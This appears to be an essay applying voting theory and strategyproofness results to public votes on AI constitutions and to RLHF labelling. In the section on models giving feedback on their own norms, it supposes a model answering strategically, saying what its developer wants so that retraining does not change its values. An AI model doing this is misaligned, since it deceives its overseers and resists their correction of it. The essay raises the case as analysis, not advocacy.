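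When the number of voters (n) doesn't divide evenly by the number of places (k), the search did find rules that work in some small cases. Peters covers most of these cases with a slightly stronger condition, under which a principle gets a place if more than n/(k+1) voters approve only that principle. No rule meets this condition and the other two when there are at least k² voters, which is 100 for a constitution with ten places.

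A later paper, *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022), finds the same conflict when people vote for parties that can win several places. Almost all the usual rules fail even a weaker requirement, that voters with no successful choice should be unable to gain by lying. One exception is Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which chooses winners so that as many voters as possible have at least one success. According to the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), the most manipulable rules are those that give small groups more than their proportional share of the places.

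Under a proportional rule, people have most reason to hide their support for principles they expect to pass anyway, so the tally may understate support for the most popular principles. If too many people free-ride on the same principle, it could lose. An organiser can avoid the conflict by dropping the cap on the number of principles and adopting any that, say, 20% of voters support. This is voting by quotas, so it is strategyproof for separable preferences, and any group that large can get its principles adopted. But the resulting text might be very long, and large parts of it might contradict each other.

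### Principles that contradict or imply each other

Three voters might be choosing among these principles: answer every medical question, never state a dose without knowing the patient's weight, and never ask for personal details. A model can follow any two of them, but not all three if someone asks about a dose without mentioning a weight. If each voter supports a different pair, every principle gets two votes out of three, and the group adopts a text that none of them would accept. An editor then has to remove a principle. If the editor removes the one with the fewest votes, a vote for one principle can cause another to be removed, which gives voters a reason to vote strategically.

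Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, study votes on logically linked propositions. Their main example is a three-member university committee that grants tenure if and only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another only at teaching, and the third only at research. The committee votes two to one that the candidate is good at teaching and two to one that the candidate is good at research, but also two to one against tenure.

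If the committee votes on the two premises and derives its decision from them, the candidate gets tenure. But the third member can prevent this by also voting against the research, which they actually think is good. If the committee votes only on tenure, nobody gains by lying, because this is an ordinary majority vote with two outcomes. However, the committee then has no agreed reasons for its decision.

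Dietrich and List show that a rule prevents such manipulation exactly when the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on members' judgments of that proposition, and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. Voting by committees has the same item-by-item structure. When propositions are logically linked, however, voting on each one separately can produce contradictions. Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem concerns agendas in which chains of implication connect every proposition to every other, as in the tenure case. On these agendas, if the rule must produce complete and consistent verdicts for any consistent set of individual opinions, and every proposition can in principle pass or fail, then only a dictatorship prevents manipulation.

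One solution is to leave some questions unanswered. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the three medical principles, and each principle needs 667 votes to pass. If all three passed, at most 333 people would have rejected each one, making at most 999 rejections in total. At least one person would then have accepted all three, which no consistent voter does. More generally, with n voters the threshold has to exceed n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest set of propositions that is inconsistent only as a whole. A bare majority is enough for pairs that contradict each other, while sets of four require 751 votes out of 1,000. The drawback is that sometimes neither a principle nor its opposite reaches the threshold. If the constitution doesn't cover a subject, the developer decides, so this safeguard transfers some power from the voters to the company.

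How much the theorem matters also depends on what voters care about. Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate, which comes from the rule, from the incentive, which comes from a person's motives. If people care only about getting the reasons right, voting on premises is strategyproof. In a tenure case with two premises, people who care only about the final decision can vote for both premises if they support tenure and against both if they oppose it. The result is then the same as in a vote on tenure alone, but the record of the group's reasons is false. Dietrich and List also note that a person can believe something without wanting the group to endorse it. For example, the owner of an oil company may believe that carbon emissions cause global warming and still want a committee to deny it.

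Anthropic's current constitution consists largely of reasons, so a public vote on it would have to include premises, such as whether people use medical figures sensibly. Most voters probably care more about how the model behaves than about such premises, which gives them a reason to answer strategically. A vote on behaviour alone would give them less reason to vote strategically, but it would produce a list of rules and leave the company to supply the reasons.

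### Putting principles in order

A constitution can contain conflicting principles if it ranks them by priority. Voters would then have to agree on the ranking, and four principles can be ranked in 24 ways. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) examines rules that merge voters' rankings into one. It assumes that voters judge the result by its Kemeny distance from their own ranking, which is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from all the ballots.

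His example has five voters and four items, labelled here as helpfulness, privacy, honesty and safety. One voter's true order is privacy, honesty, safety, helpfulness. When everyone votes honestly, the Kemeny rule returns safety, helpfulness, privacy, honesty, which reverses four of this voter's six pairs. If the voter falsely ranks honesty above privacy, the result changes to honesty, safety, helpfulness, privacy, which reverses only three of the voter's true pairs.

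Lederer proves that this problem extends beyond the Kemeny rule. The theorem covers any rule that treats all voters alike and puts one item above another whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategyproof with at least five items and an even number of voters, or with four items and a number of voters divisible by four. The theorem therefore applies to a vote by 1,000 people on the order of four or more principles. With four items and three or five voters, some rules meet all these conditions, including strategyproofness. A companion theorem, which also covers odd numbers of voters, concerns rules that follow the majority on every pair whenever this gives a consistent ranking. No such rule is strategyproof with at least four items and at least nine voters, except possibly for four small even numbers of voters that the proof leaves out. The main theorem began as a computer search, and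 the smallest proof Lederer found involves about 200 combinations of ballots, but a proof-checking program has confirmed the theorem.

Counting pairs is a questionable measure of what people want from a priority order. In the example, the false ballot moved privacy, the voter's first priority, from third place to last. A voter who cares mainly about the top priority, or about one particular conflict, might prefer the result of the honest ballot. Lederer notes that other distance measures may lead to different results.

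Voters can sometimes gain a lot by casting a false ballot. Lederer scores each voter by the number of pairs of items that the result ranks as they do, then calculates how much a false ballot could multiply that score in the worst case. For rules that award points by position, like the Borda count, there is no limit, because a voter with a score of zero can sometimes gain. For the Kemeny rule with ten items, the factor is between 35 and 45. It falls to 8 for a rule that orders items by the worst position any voter gives them. But in a large public vote, almost every principle will have someone who ranks it last, so the tie-break would decide nearly everything.

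With three items, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, given suitable tie-breaking. (Dietrich and List's theorem also applies to rankings of three items, but it requires honest voting to be safe for a much wider range of preferences over the results.) An organiser could therefore ask the public to rank three broad aims and leave finer conflicts to judgement. Whoever groups the principles into those aims would have considerable influence.

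### Norms that lie on a scale

Some norms are a matter of degree, and these allow a different escape from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose voters choose how strict a model should be with medical questions, from 0 to 10. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Five voters have their favourites at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The median, or middle value, is 5, and the mean is 5.4. If the voter at 8 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.8, which this voter prefers, but the median stays at 5. (Training that averages people's ratings query by query raises a similar problem.)

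Nobody can gain by lying under the median rule. A voter whose favourite is above the median can change the result only by reporting something below it, which moves the median further from their favourite. The reverse holds for voters below the median, and a voter whose favourite is the median already has the best result. Voters don't have to dislike moves in both directions equally for this to work. Someone whose favourite is 5 might much prefer 9 to 4 and still couldn't gain by lying. As with separable preferences, whether honest voting is safe for a voter depends only on that voter's own preferences, whatever the others want.

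Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules that work this way when ballots state only a favourite point. If a rule treats the n voters alike and never picks an option when everyone would prefer another, it takes the median of their n favourites and n − 1 fixed numbers, which economists call phantom voters. With five voters, two phantoms at 0 and two at 10 cancel out and leave the ordinary median, which is 5. One at 0 and three at 10 raise the result to 8. A developer could build extra caution into the count like this without giving anyone a reason to lie. A strategyproof rule can therefore favour one side heavily, and voters would have to know where the phantoms are to notice.

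Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of Moulin's results for any subset of the number line, so the options may also be a few separate levels. The original medical example has three such levels, in the order refusal, cautions and full answers. All seven voters have single-peaked preferences on this line. Three favour refusal, one favours cautions and three favour full answers, so the median rule selects cautions without any strategic voting. With the same preferences, plurality gave the voter who favoured cautions a reason to lie. Single-peaked preferences therefore make honest voting safe only if the organiser also picks a rule that uses them.

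*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) reports that its results also cover separable preferences over more than one dimension, so a vote could take a median on each of several scales. A yes-or-no vote is a scale with two points, on which majority rule picks the median. But a voter's preference on one scale must not depend on the result on another. Someone who would accept a less strict model only if it gave more warnings has the same problem as voter 1 with P and Q.

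Whether a norm is a single scale depends on how people think about it, and a numbered ballot doesn't make it one. Answer length, the number of warnings and the level of confidence below which a model should admit doubt are plausibly single scales. "Strictness" is less clear, because it can mean refusing more often, adding more warnings or demanding more evidence about who is asking, so two people who both choose 5 may want quite different models.

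Other voters may dislike the middle most. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) compares siting a school, where single-peaked preferences are natural, with siting a prison. Each resident has a worst location for the prison, usually their own, and likes other places more the further they are from it. Such preferences are single-dipped. Someone could have similar preferences about medical answers, believing that half an answer about doses is more dangerous than either a refusal or a full explanation. Suppose this voter likes 10 best, 5 least and 3 somewhat more than 5, while the other four report 2, 3, 5 and 9. An honest report of 10 gives a median of 5. A report of 0 gives 3, which the voter prefers, so the median rule rewards a dishonest report. If everyone had single-dipped preferences, all the favourites would be at the two ends, and a majority vote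 between them would be safe from strategic voting.

Honest voting can remain safe even when training is imperfect. Suppose a text that specifies strictness 5 produces a model that behaves like a 7. As long as stricter texts always produce stricter models, a voter with single-peaked preferences over behaviour also has single-peaked preferences over texts. Their peak is the text that produces the behaviour they like best. To identify that text, they have to understand the training process, but they still don't need to guess how others will vote.

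### Whether discussion can create a common scale

If people don't already share a scale, discussion might give them one. Dryzek and List (2003) argue in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* that deliberation can promote the conditions for meaningful collective decisions. They see theorems like Gibbard's as a reason to add discussion to voting, not as proof that democracy is impossible. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) explains how this could work through a "meta-consensus", in which people agree on what their disagreement is about, even if they still disagree on what to do.

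In his account, people first identify a common issue through discussion, such as a trade-off between the economy and the environment. They then agree on how the options line up along it. Finally, each person settles on a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. In a discussion of medical advice, people might see their dispute as a trade-off between preventing harm and giving useful information, and agree that answering with cautions lies between refusing and answering in full. A person who had ranked cautions last might then reconsider. If everyone completed these steps, the median rule would be strategyproof.

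It is less clear that discussion will produce single-peaked preferences than that such preferences would help. William Riker, a political scientist and prominent critic of the idea of a popular will, accepted that they would help but expected discussion to produce them only on "issues of minor importance". List reports some evidence that discussion has this effect, from surveys of people before and after they took part in organised discussions, but the effect was smaller on issues where opinions were probably more fixed. This is a concern for AI constitutions because people are also likely to have firm views on the subjects where a public vote would matter most.

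Aldred (2004), in a comment also titled *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, welcomed the attempt to reconcile the two fields but questioned parts of the argument. List attributes to Aldred, among others, the objection that many issues don't fit on a single line. He replies that weaker kinds of structure are enough to keep majority preferences free of cycles. For example, cycles can't arise if every group of three options includes one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. This reply works better for cycles than for strategic voting, because a voter asked for a full ranking can submit one that doesn't fit the shared structure and create a cycle on purpose, hoping that the tie-break will favour them. The median rule prevents this by asking only for a favourite point.

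A shared scale doesn't guarantee a compromise either. List points out that preferences can be both single-peaked and polarised. If three of five voters are at 1 and two are at 9, the median is 1, but if one of the three moves to 9, the median does too. The mean would fall in between, but it would also give voters a reason to exaggerate.

Discussion is also open to strategy. List describes his theorem about deliberation, which he treats as a process that turns people's initial rankings into revised ones. Suppose the process can start from any rankings, always ends in proper rankings, preserves unanimous agreement, and doesn't make people always ignore their own initial views. Suppose also that the revised rankings of any two options depend only on how people initially ranked those two, which protects the process against strategic misrepresentation. With three or more options, the only process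 that meets all these conditions is one in which nobody changes their mind. List considers the last condition too restrictive, since it is reasonable to learn from what others think about a third option, but without it people may gain by misstating their views during the discussion. They may also argue for whichever scale suits them, because the group's middle position on medical advice may be quite different if it thinks about safety than if it thinks about respect for adults.

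Discussion may also make honest voting on separate principles less safe. Participants who talk through a whole constitution are likely to notice connections between its parts, for instance that giving exact doses is acceptable only if the model asks about weight. Such preferences are better informed than a plain yes or no to each principle, but they aren't separable. So discussion could give people single-peaked preferences on each principle and still leave them guessing how others will vote on the other principles.

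## Voting on norms that will govern the voters

Most people who vote on an AI constitution will use the model or deal with others who do. The voter who wanted the model to give exact doses only if it also asks about weight may have a child who takes the medicine. Gibbard's theorem still applies to these voters, even though the idea of a sincere ballot may seem to make sense only when people choose for strangers, not when they make rules for themselves.

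But Gibbard's theorem doesn't assume sincere ballots, and it doesn't depend on why people rank the outcomes as they do. If one man ranks refusal last because he needs the doses himself, and someone else has the same ranking but is thinking only of others, the same ballots serve them both.

Personal stakes could help by narrowing the range of rankings that people hold. They must do this to some extent, because nobody who takes a medicine wants a model to invent the dose. But the seven voters in the original example could all be patients and still have the rankings that caused trouble under plurality. Honest voting is safe only when preferences have a particular structure, such as separability, and living under the norms can just as easily destroy that structure as create it.

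### What counts as honest

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences from their ethical preferences. Subjective preferences are what the person actually wants, from any mix of selfish and unselfish motives, while ethical preferences are what the person wants when trying to be impartial. Harsanyi's test of impartiality is to choose as if one had an equal chance of being anyone in the society.

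Suppose 10 of every 100 users are experienced patients who know their medicines well, and the three medical policies are worth the following amounts to each kind of user.

| | A (refuse) | B (answer with cautions) | C (answer fully) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced patient | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Other user | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Average over all 100 users | 1.8 | 9.4 | 6.4 |

An experienced patient prefers C to B for herself, but prefers B to C if she applies Harsanyi's test. If she votes for C in a straight vote between the two, she reports what she wants honestly but misreports what she thinks is right. Majority rule is strategyproof for either ranking, but it can't make her use the one the organiser intended. The wording of the question might, since "Which answers do you want?" and "Which answers should everyone get?" tend to prompt different votes.

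When some people vote for their own interests and others for what they think is right, the result may reflect neither the majority's interests nor its principles. Suppose ten people choose between B and C. Four would gain from C but believe B is right. The other six would gain from B, though two of them believe C is right. If the first four vote for their interests and the other six for their principles, C wins by six votes to four, although only four people gain from it and only two think it right. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this as the mixed-motivation problem in 1994. Each ballot honestly expresses either the voter's interests or the voter's principles, so checking for strategic voting would not reveal the problem.

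Asking everyone to vote ethically would make the tally easier to interpret, but the theorem applies to rankings of any kind, including ethical ones. A public-spirited voter whose favourite is B may vote for C to keep out A. If voters agreed on the facts, Harsanyi's test would lead them to the same ranking, and they would have no reason to vote strategically. In the example, though, the ethical ranking depends on the share of users who are experienced patients, and anyone who believes it is above 40% will put C first. People can easily disagree about that share, and those who gain from C have a motive to believe it is above 40%.

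The theory of expressive voting gives a reason to expect ethical voting in large electorates. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that a single ballot so rarely changes the result that people vote largely for the satisfaction of expressing something. Suppose C is worth 100 more than B to the experienced patient, while voting for what she thinks right gives her satisfaction worth 1. Her best ballot depends on how likely the other votes are to tie.

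| Other voters | Chance that she is pivotal | Average gain from voting for C |
|---|---|---|
| 6, each equally likely to vote either way | 31% | 31 |
| 1,000, each equally likely to vote either way | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000, each with a 55% chance of voting for B | about 1 in 6,000 | less than 0.02 |

She votes for C in the first two cases and for B in the third. So voters are much more tempted to vote for themselves, or to vote strategically at all, in a small panel than in a mass vote with a likely winner. Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover the satisfaction a voter gets from what her ballot expresses, because that satisfaction doesn't depend on the outcome. If she cares about it enough, the same ballot is best for her whatever the others do.

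But people who vote expressively don't necessarily express their ethical views. They may also enjoy using a vote to annoy a technology company or to side with their political party. A mass vote might then contain few strategic ballots and still be a poor guide to the norms people would want to live with.

### When one vote affects the next

A norm for an AI model can change later votes on its norms. Many voters may ask the model what is on the ballot, and campaigners may use it to write leaflets. Suppose norm 1 would have the model help anyone campaigning about its constitution. One voter finds this mildly objectionable and values it at −1. Norm 2, which comes to a vote next year, would have the model give full medical answers, and the same voter values it at 5. The people who want norm 2 are scattered and have little money, so the model's help would raise the norm's chance of passing from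 0.3 to 0.6.

The voter's expected value is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 without norm 1 and −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2 with it. The voter therefore supports norm 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

This ballot is insincere if the outcome is norm 1 alone, because the voter dislikes that norm. It is sincere if the outcome includes everything that follows from the vote, because the voter does prefer the course of events that begins with norm 1. The broader definition fits Gibbard's theorem better, since his outcomes are whatever finally happens. But someone who reads the tally to find out whether the public likes campaign help will assume the narrower one.

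The voter's preferences about the two norms are separable. Both together are worth 4, norm 1 alone −1, norm 2 alone 5 and neither 0, so the voter is better off without norm 1, whatever happens to norm 2. If both norms were on the same ballot, the voter could safely vote no on the first and yes on the second. But the argument for honest voting on separate principles depends on everyone else's ballots staying fixed, and here the result on norm 1 changes how other people vote on norm 2.

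The voter must again guess what other people will do next year, because the best ballot this year depends on it. The voter gains from norm 1 only if it raises the chance of norm 2 by more than 0.2. If opponents of norm 2 would use the model's help nearly as well as its supporters, norm 2's chance might rise only to 0.4, and supporting norm 1 would then leave the voter 0.5 worse off.

Opponents of full medical answers can make the same calculation. Someone who values campaign help at 1 and full medical answers at −5 can expect −1.5 without norm 1 and −2 with it, so they vote against a norm they like. If enough people vote this way, the result on campaign help will mostly reflect their views on medical answers.

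One remedy is to delay the effect of a norm until after the next vote. If norm 1 can't operate before the vote on norm 2, the chance stays at 0.3 either way and the voter has no reason to support norm 1. The US constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next election to the House of Representatives. However, a delay protects only the votes held during it, and a norm delayed by two years may govern a model quite unlike the one voters had in mind. Organisers could instead leave most norms alone and set fixed rules for how the model talks about the ballot during a campaign.

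### When norms change who votes

A norm can also change the electorate. Suppose only users may vote, and the three of the seven who want full answers leave the service once refusal passes. Refusal is then secure, because three of the four remaining voters support it.

Economists have studied this problem in clubs whose members vote on whom to admit. In Kevin Roberts's *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999), each change of membership changes the majority that will decide on the next one, so members have to consider how newcomers will vote. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin generalised the problem in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, an elite that rules alone would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the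 future, it keeps absolute rule, even though both groups would be better off under a constitutional monarchy.

The same could happen with a model's users. Suppose four people use a model that refuses medical questions, and each values this policy at 5 per year. They would all prefer answers with cautions, which they value at 6, but that policy would attract five new users who would outvote them the next year and choose full answers, which the original four value at 0. Switching would therefore give the four users 6 for one year and nothing afterwards, so they do better to keep refusal if they care about even one further year. All four vote against cautions despite preferring them, and an observer who took the ballots at face value would conclude that nobody wanted cautions.

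A developer may reason like the elite. It might see some benefit in letting the public vote on the tone and length of a model's responses, but refuse because it expects the public would then demand votes on everything else.

The problem is smaller if the electorate doesn't depend on the norms. A panel chosen at random from the whole population doesn't lose members when people stop using the model, and it will include some who already have. But it also gives votes to people who will never use the model.

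### Choosing the rule for choosing

A process meant to last needs a rule for amending itself, and voters may have to choose that rule too. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proposed that a consistent voting rule should choose itself when a society uses it to choose among rules. Voters are assumed to judge each rule by its result, so if one rule would select text a and another text b, everyone who prefers a votes for the first rule.

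*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example in which the Borda count, used to choose between itself and a rival rule, selects the rival. Two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, b wins by nine points to eight for a. The rival rule is a dictatorship of the first voter, which selects a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship. The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two candidates, so it selects the dictatorship.

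A rule can pass the test and have few other merits. In another of their examples, 19 voters rank four options so that the Borda count, plurality, a runoff and any rule that follows head-to-head majorities all choose different winners. The voters then rank the four rules in the same order as the options those rules choose, so each rule selects itself. A group that used one of these rules to choose among the four would therefore keep the rule it started with.

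Koray's theorem covers voting rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone ranks first. Such a rule chooses itself over every list of rival rules, for every set of rankings, if and only if it is dictatorial. A dictatorship always chooses itself because no rival can give the dictator a better result. Koray also shows that a rule of this kind always chooses itself exactly when it is strategyproof and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A public that can change its voting rule may therefore have a reason to manipulate the rule as well as the ballots.

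Koray and Slinko think the test is too strong, because a rule has to win even against rivals that no society would consider. They show that some rules without a dictator can pass if a constitution first excludes every rule that might pick an option when everyone prefers another. The Borda count in the example still fails, because a dictatorship never picks such an option and so stays on the list. They also mention work by Nicolas Houy in which voters judge rules by their intrinsic merits, so a voter might reject a dictatorship that would benefit them. Those voters have something like Harsanyi's ethical preferences, but about procedures.

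Results are more encouraging when the only question is how many votes a change should need. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) studies groups that vote on one proposed change at a time. Each voter knows how likely they are to support a future change but not what it will be, and gets a payoff of 1 if their side wins and 0 otherwise. A threshold is *self-stable* if, when it is in force, no other threshold could get enough votes to replace it.

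If everyone is equally likely to support change, everyone prefers simple majority rule. This holds even in a conservative group whose members each have a 1% chance of supporting any given change. When six out of ten members do support a change, each member is more likely to be among the six than among the four, so each wants the six to win.

When voters differ, there may be no self-stable threshold. In an example with five voters, three have an even chance of supporting a change, one has a 3/8 chance and one has a 3/16 chance. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If a change needs three votes, the first three can lower the threshold to two. If it needs two votes, the other two can raise it to three, so the group could go back and forth indefinitely.

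A separate threshold for amendments solves this. In the example, the group could let two votes pass ordinary changes but require three to change the threshold. The two people who want to raise it then can't do so. However, a threshold below half lets different minorities keep reversing each other's decisions.

The separate threshold for amendments protects the voting rule only if it is high enough. Many constitutions combine majority rule with a two-thirds requirement for amendments, but Barberà and Jackson show that voters can still replace majority rule under this arrangement. Suppose five of 16 voters almost never support change and 11 almost always do. Whenever six people support a change, nearly all of them are among the 11, so each of the 11 probably agrees with it and wants six votes to be enough. Eleven is more than two-thirds of 16, so they can lower the threshold for ordinary decisions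 from a majority of nine to six. Majority rule is certain to survive in every such group only if amendments need unanimous consent, or all but one vote when the number of voters is odd.

If changing a voting threshold takes fewer votes than meeting it, people who can't meet it may try to change it instead. In California, school bonds and the taxes to pay for them needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote. An AI developer could make the same mistake by requiring a two-thirds vote to change hard rules but only a bare majority to decide which rules are hard.

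A high amendment threshold would also weaken the incentive to vote strategically in the earlier two-vote example. If norm 2 needed two-thirds support, campaign help might raise its chance only from 0.05 to 0.15. That gain is worth 0.5 to the voter, less than the loss of 1 from norm 1, so the voter honestly opposes norm 1. But the harder a text is to amend, the more voters can gain by influencing the first version. Askell and colleagues expect Claude's constitution to change in important ways, and some of its current thinking may turn out to be wrong. If amendments required unanimity among 1,000 people, one person could block the correction of such errors.

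### Voting behind a veil of ignorance

A group could also choose its rules behind a "veil of ignorance", before its members know how the rules will affect them. In Barberà and Jackson's model, people who didn't know how likely they were to support change would all choose majority rule, because it gives the highest average satisfaction and each person's expected satisfaction would equal that average.

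In the model, every win is equally valuable, which is doubtful for norms that affect health or safety. Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, explain that supermajority rules are meant for cases where a minority would probably lose more than the majority gains. Suppose each supporter of a norm gains 1 from it and each opponent loses 3. If 60 out of 100 people support it, the total is 60 − 120 = −60, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred would want it to fail. The gains match the losses at 75 supporters. Behind the veil, people would therefore want a threshold of about 75% for such norms, and none would have a selfish reason to want a different one. Experimenters have tested whether people choose this way.

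It is hard to put real voters behind such a veil, because people already know whether they have a chronic illness or write software for a living. Delaying when norms take effect helps a little, since fewer people can predict their needs in five years than their needs next month. Barberà and Jackson note that a choice made in ignorance would set only the starting point, and that once people learned their positions, only self-stable rules would survive. A choice made behind the veil therefore needs a high amendment threshold to protect it.

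### Letting users decide for themselves

If the seven voters could each choose how the model answers their own medical questions, three would get refusals, one would get cautions and three would get full answers. Everyone would get their first choice, and nobody would need to guess what the others were doing. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, even though there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations of settings and no dictator. The theorem allows people to hold any preferences about the whole combination, while this example assumes that each person cares only about their own setting.

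Developers already leave some choices to individuals. Users can override OpenAI's defaults, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Competition between developers could give people more options. Carlsmith (2026) says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that a published constitution helps people make an informed choice of AI, which is especially useful if there are many constitutions to choose from.

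Letting people set the norms that affect only themselves would shorten the ballot considerably. If seven of ten yes-or-no norms are private in this sense, the public chooses among 2³ = 8 possible texts instead of 1,024. The remaining norms affect other people, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks, impersonates real people or writes political messages. Eight outcomes are still enough for Gibbard's theorem to apply, and people probably disagree most about these norms. They also include any norm that affects later votes, since what a model tells one voter about the ballot can change the rules that apply to others.

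People can also be strategic about where to draw the line between private and public. The three people who want full medical answers have a strong reason to argue that dosage is a private matter, even if they doubt it, because they would then get those answers without having to win a vote on them. The three who want refusals might likewise claim to worry about theft or poisoning so that dosage is treated as a public matter. A vote on what counts as private is therefore likely to reflect which medical answers people want the model to give.

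People may also care sincerely about each other's settings. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that when people have such preferences, letting each choose privately can lead to a result that everyone likes less than another possible one. Suppose there are three possible results: only a cautious user gets full answers, only a bold user does, or nobody does. The cautious user would most like nobody to get them, but would rather get them herself than let the bold user have them. The bold user would most like the cautious user to get them, because he thinks they would do her the most good, but would rather get them himself than have nobody get them. If each chooses only for themselves, the cautious user declines and the bold user accepts, even though both would prefer that only the cautious user got full answers. Private settings therefore work well for tone and length, where few people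 mind what others receive, and less well for subjects like medicine, sex and politics.

### Models that help write their own norms

An AI constitution governs a model more directly than it governs any voter, so Anthropic consulted Claude models when writing Claude's constitution. According to Askell and colleagues, several models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. Anthropic now collects feedback on the framework from current models and would like to develop more formal ways of doing so. It has also committed to asking for Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. This feedback is not a vote, because Anthropic makes the decision.

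The players in a game form need not be human. If a model's feedback can change the text, giving feedback is an action in Gibbard's sense, and the theorem's question about best actions applies to any model that consistently ranks possible texts. That question does not depend on whether models are conscious or have moral status, about which Anthropic is deeply uncertain.

For the system card that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave four of its models the full constitution by Askell and colleagues and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Mythos Preview answered yes in its opening sentence every time. Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, after discussing tensions in the document. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in only 48% of its answers, and Haiku 4.5 in only 16%.

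These figures are weak evidence that the text is good for the models, or that they would have chosen it. Anthropic trains its models on the constitution, and Mythos Preview pointed out in every answer that asking such a model for its opinion is circular. Club members in Roberts's model had to worry that newcomers would change the rules, but a developer can train each new generation of models to approve of the rules. A constitution could become self-stable in this way whatever its merits. The differences between the four models suggest, though, that training doesn't automatically produce approval.

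Harsanyi's distinction is also hard to apply here. When asked for the weakest provision, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku most often named the framework for accepting human oversight and correction, in 40% to 80% of answers. A model might object to the framework because it judges the reasoning unsound or because the framework restricts the model itself, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

A model that knows its answers will affect its training may also have a reason to answer strategically. Suppose a model expects that an answer its developer dislikes will lead to retraining that weakens its honesty. It might then give the answer it thinks the developer wants, even if it believes another is right, so that later versions stay honest. Like someone voting for norm 1, it would be accepting a small loss now to influence which norms prevail later.

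Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to commit to asking both Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus about every change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them. This would give the model more influence than it has now, because its objections would be harder to ignore. The model would then have more reason to consider what each answer will achieve. Giving models votes would raise another problem, because the developer decides how many copies to run as well as how to train them.

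In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that consultation with the human public has hardly begun. Abiri objects that publishing a constitution doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it governs, and that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the company's own experiment with public input.

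## Formal models of people who misreport preferences to steer training

A developer can also consult people without showing them any principles, by asking them to compare a model's answers. In RLHF, a labeler might see two replies to a question about a painkiller and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to give answers that score well. Because labelers' choices affect how the model behaves, a labeler who expects to dislike the result has a reason to misreport which answer they prefer.

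### Clicks as votes

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person who values two answers at u and v chooses the first with probability σ(u − v), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They choose the answer they value more 73% of the time if the values differ by 1, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 5. The estimated strength of a preference therefore depends on how consistently the person chooses, so someone can exaggerate a preference just by choosing the same way every time.

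Labelers disagree, but the usual method pools their choices as if they came from one person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, the resulting scores rank answers by Borda count, which here means each answer's average win rate against the others.

In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point each time someone ranks it above another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A model that gives the top-scoring answer therefore answers red, although a majority likes blue best. But if two of the blue supporters misreport by choosing green over red, red drops to 5 points and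 blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing this rule with maximal lotteries. These always choose an option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one, and can otherwise spread the probability over several. This solves the colour example, where blue beats every other option. But no strategyproof lottery rule can guarantee victory to an option that beats all the others, so people would still sometimes gain by misreporting.

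### How one labeler can outweigh ten

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who care about how the final model behaves. Each answer has d features, such as its length or number of warnings, and a labeler's reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of them. Each of k labelers compares n pairs of answers that the developer has picked in advance. An honest labeler chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their real weights, while a strategic one chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives labelers the highest average reward.

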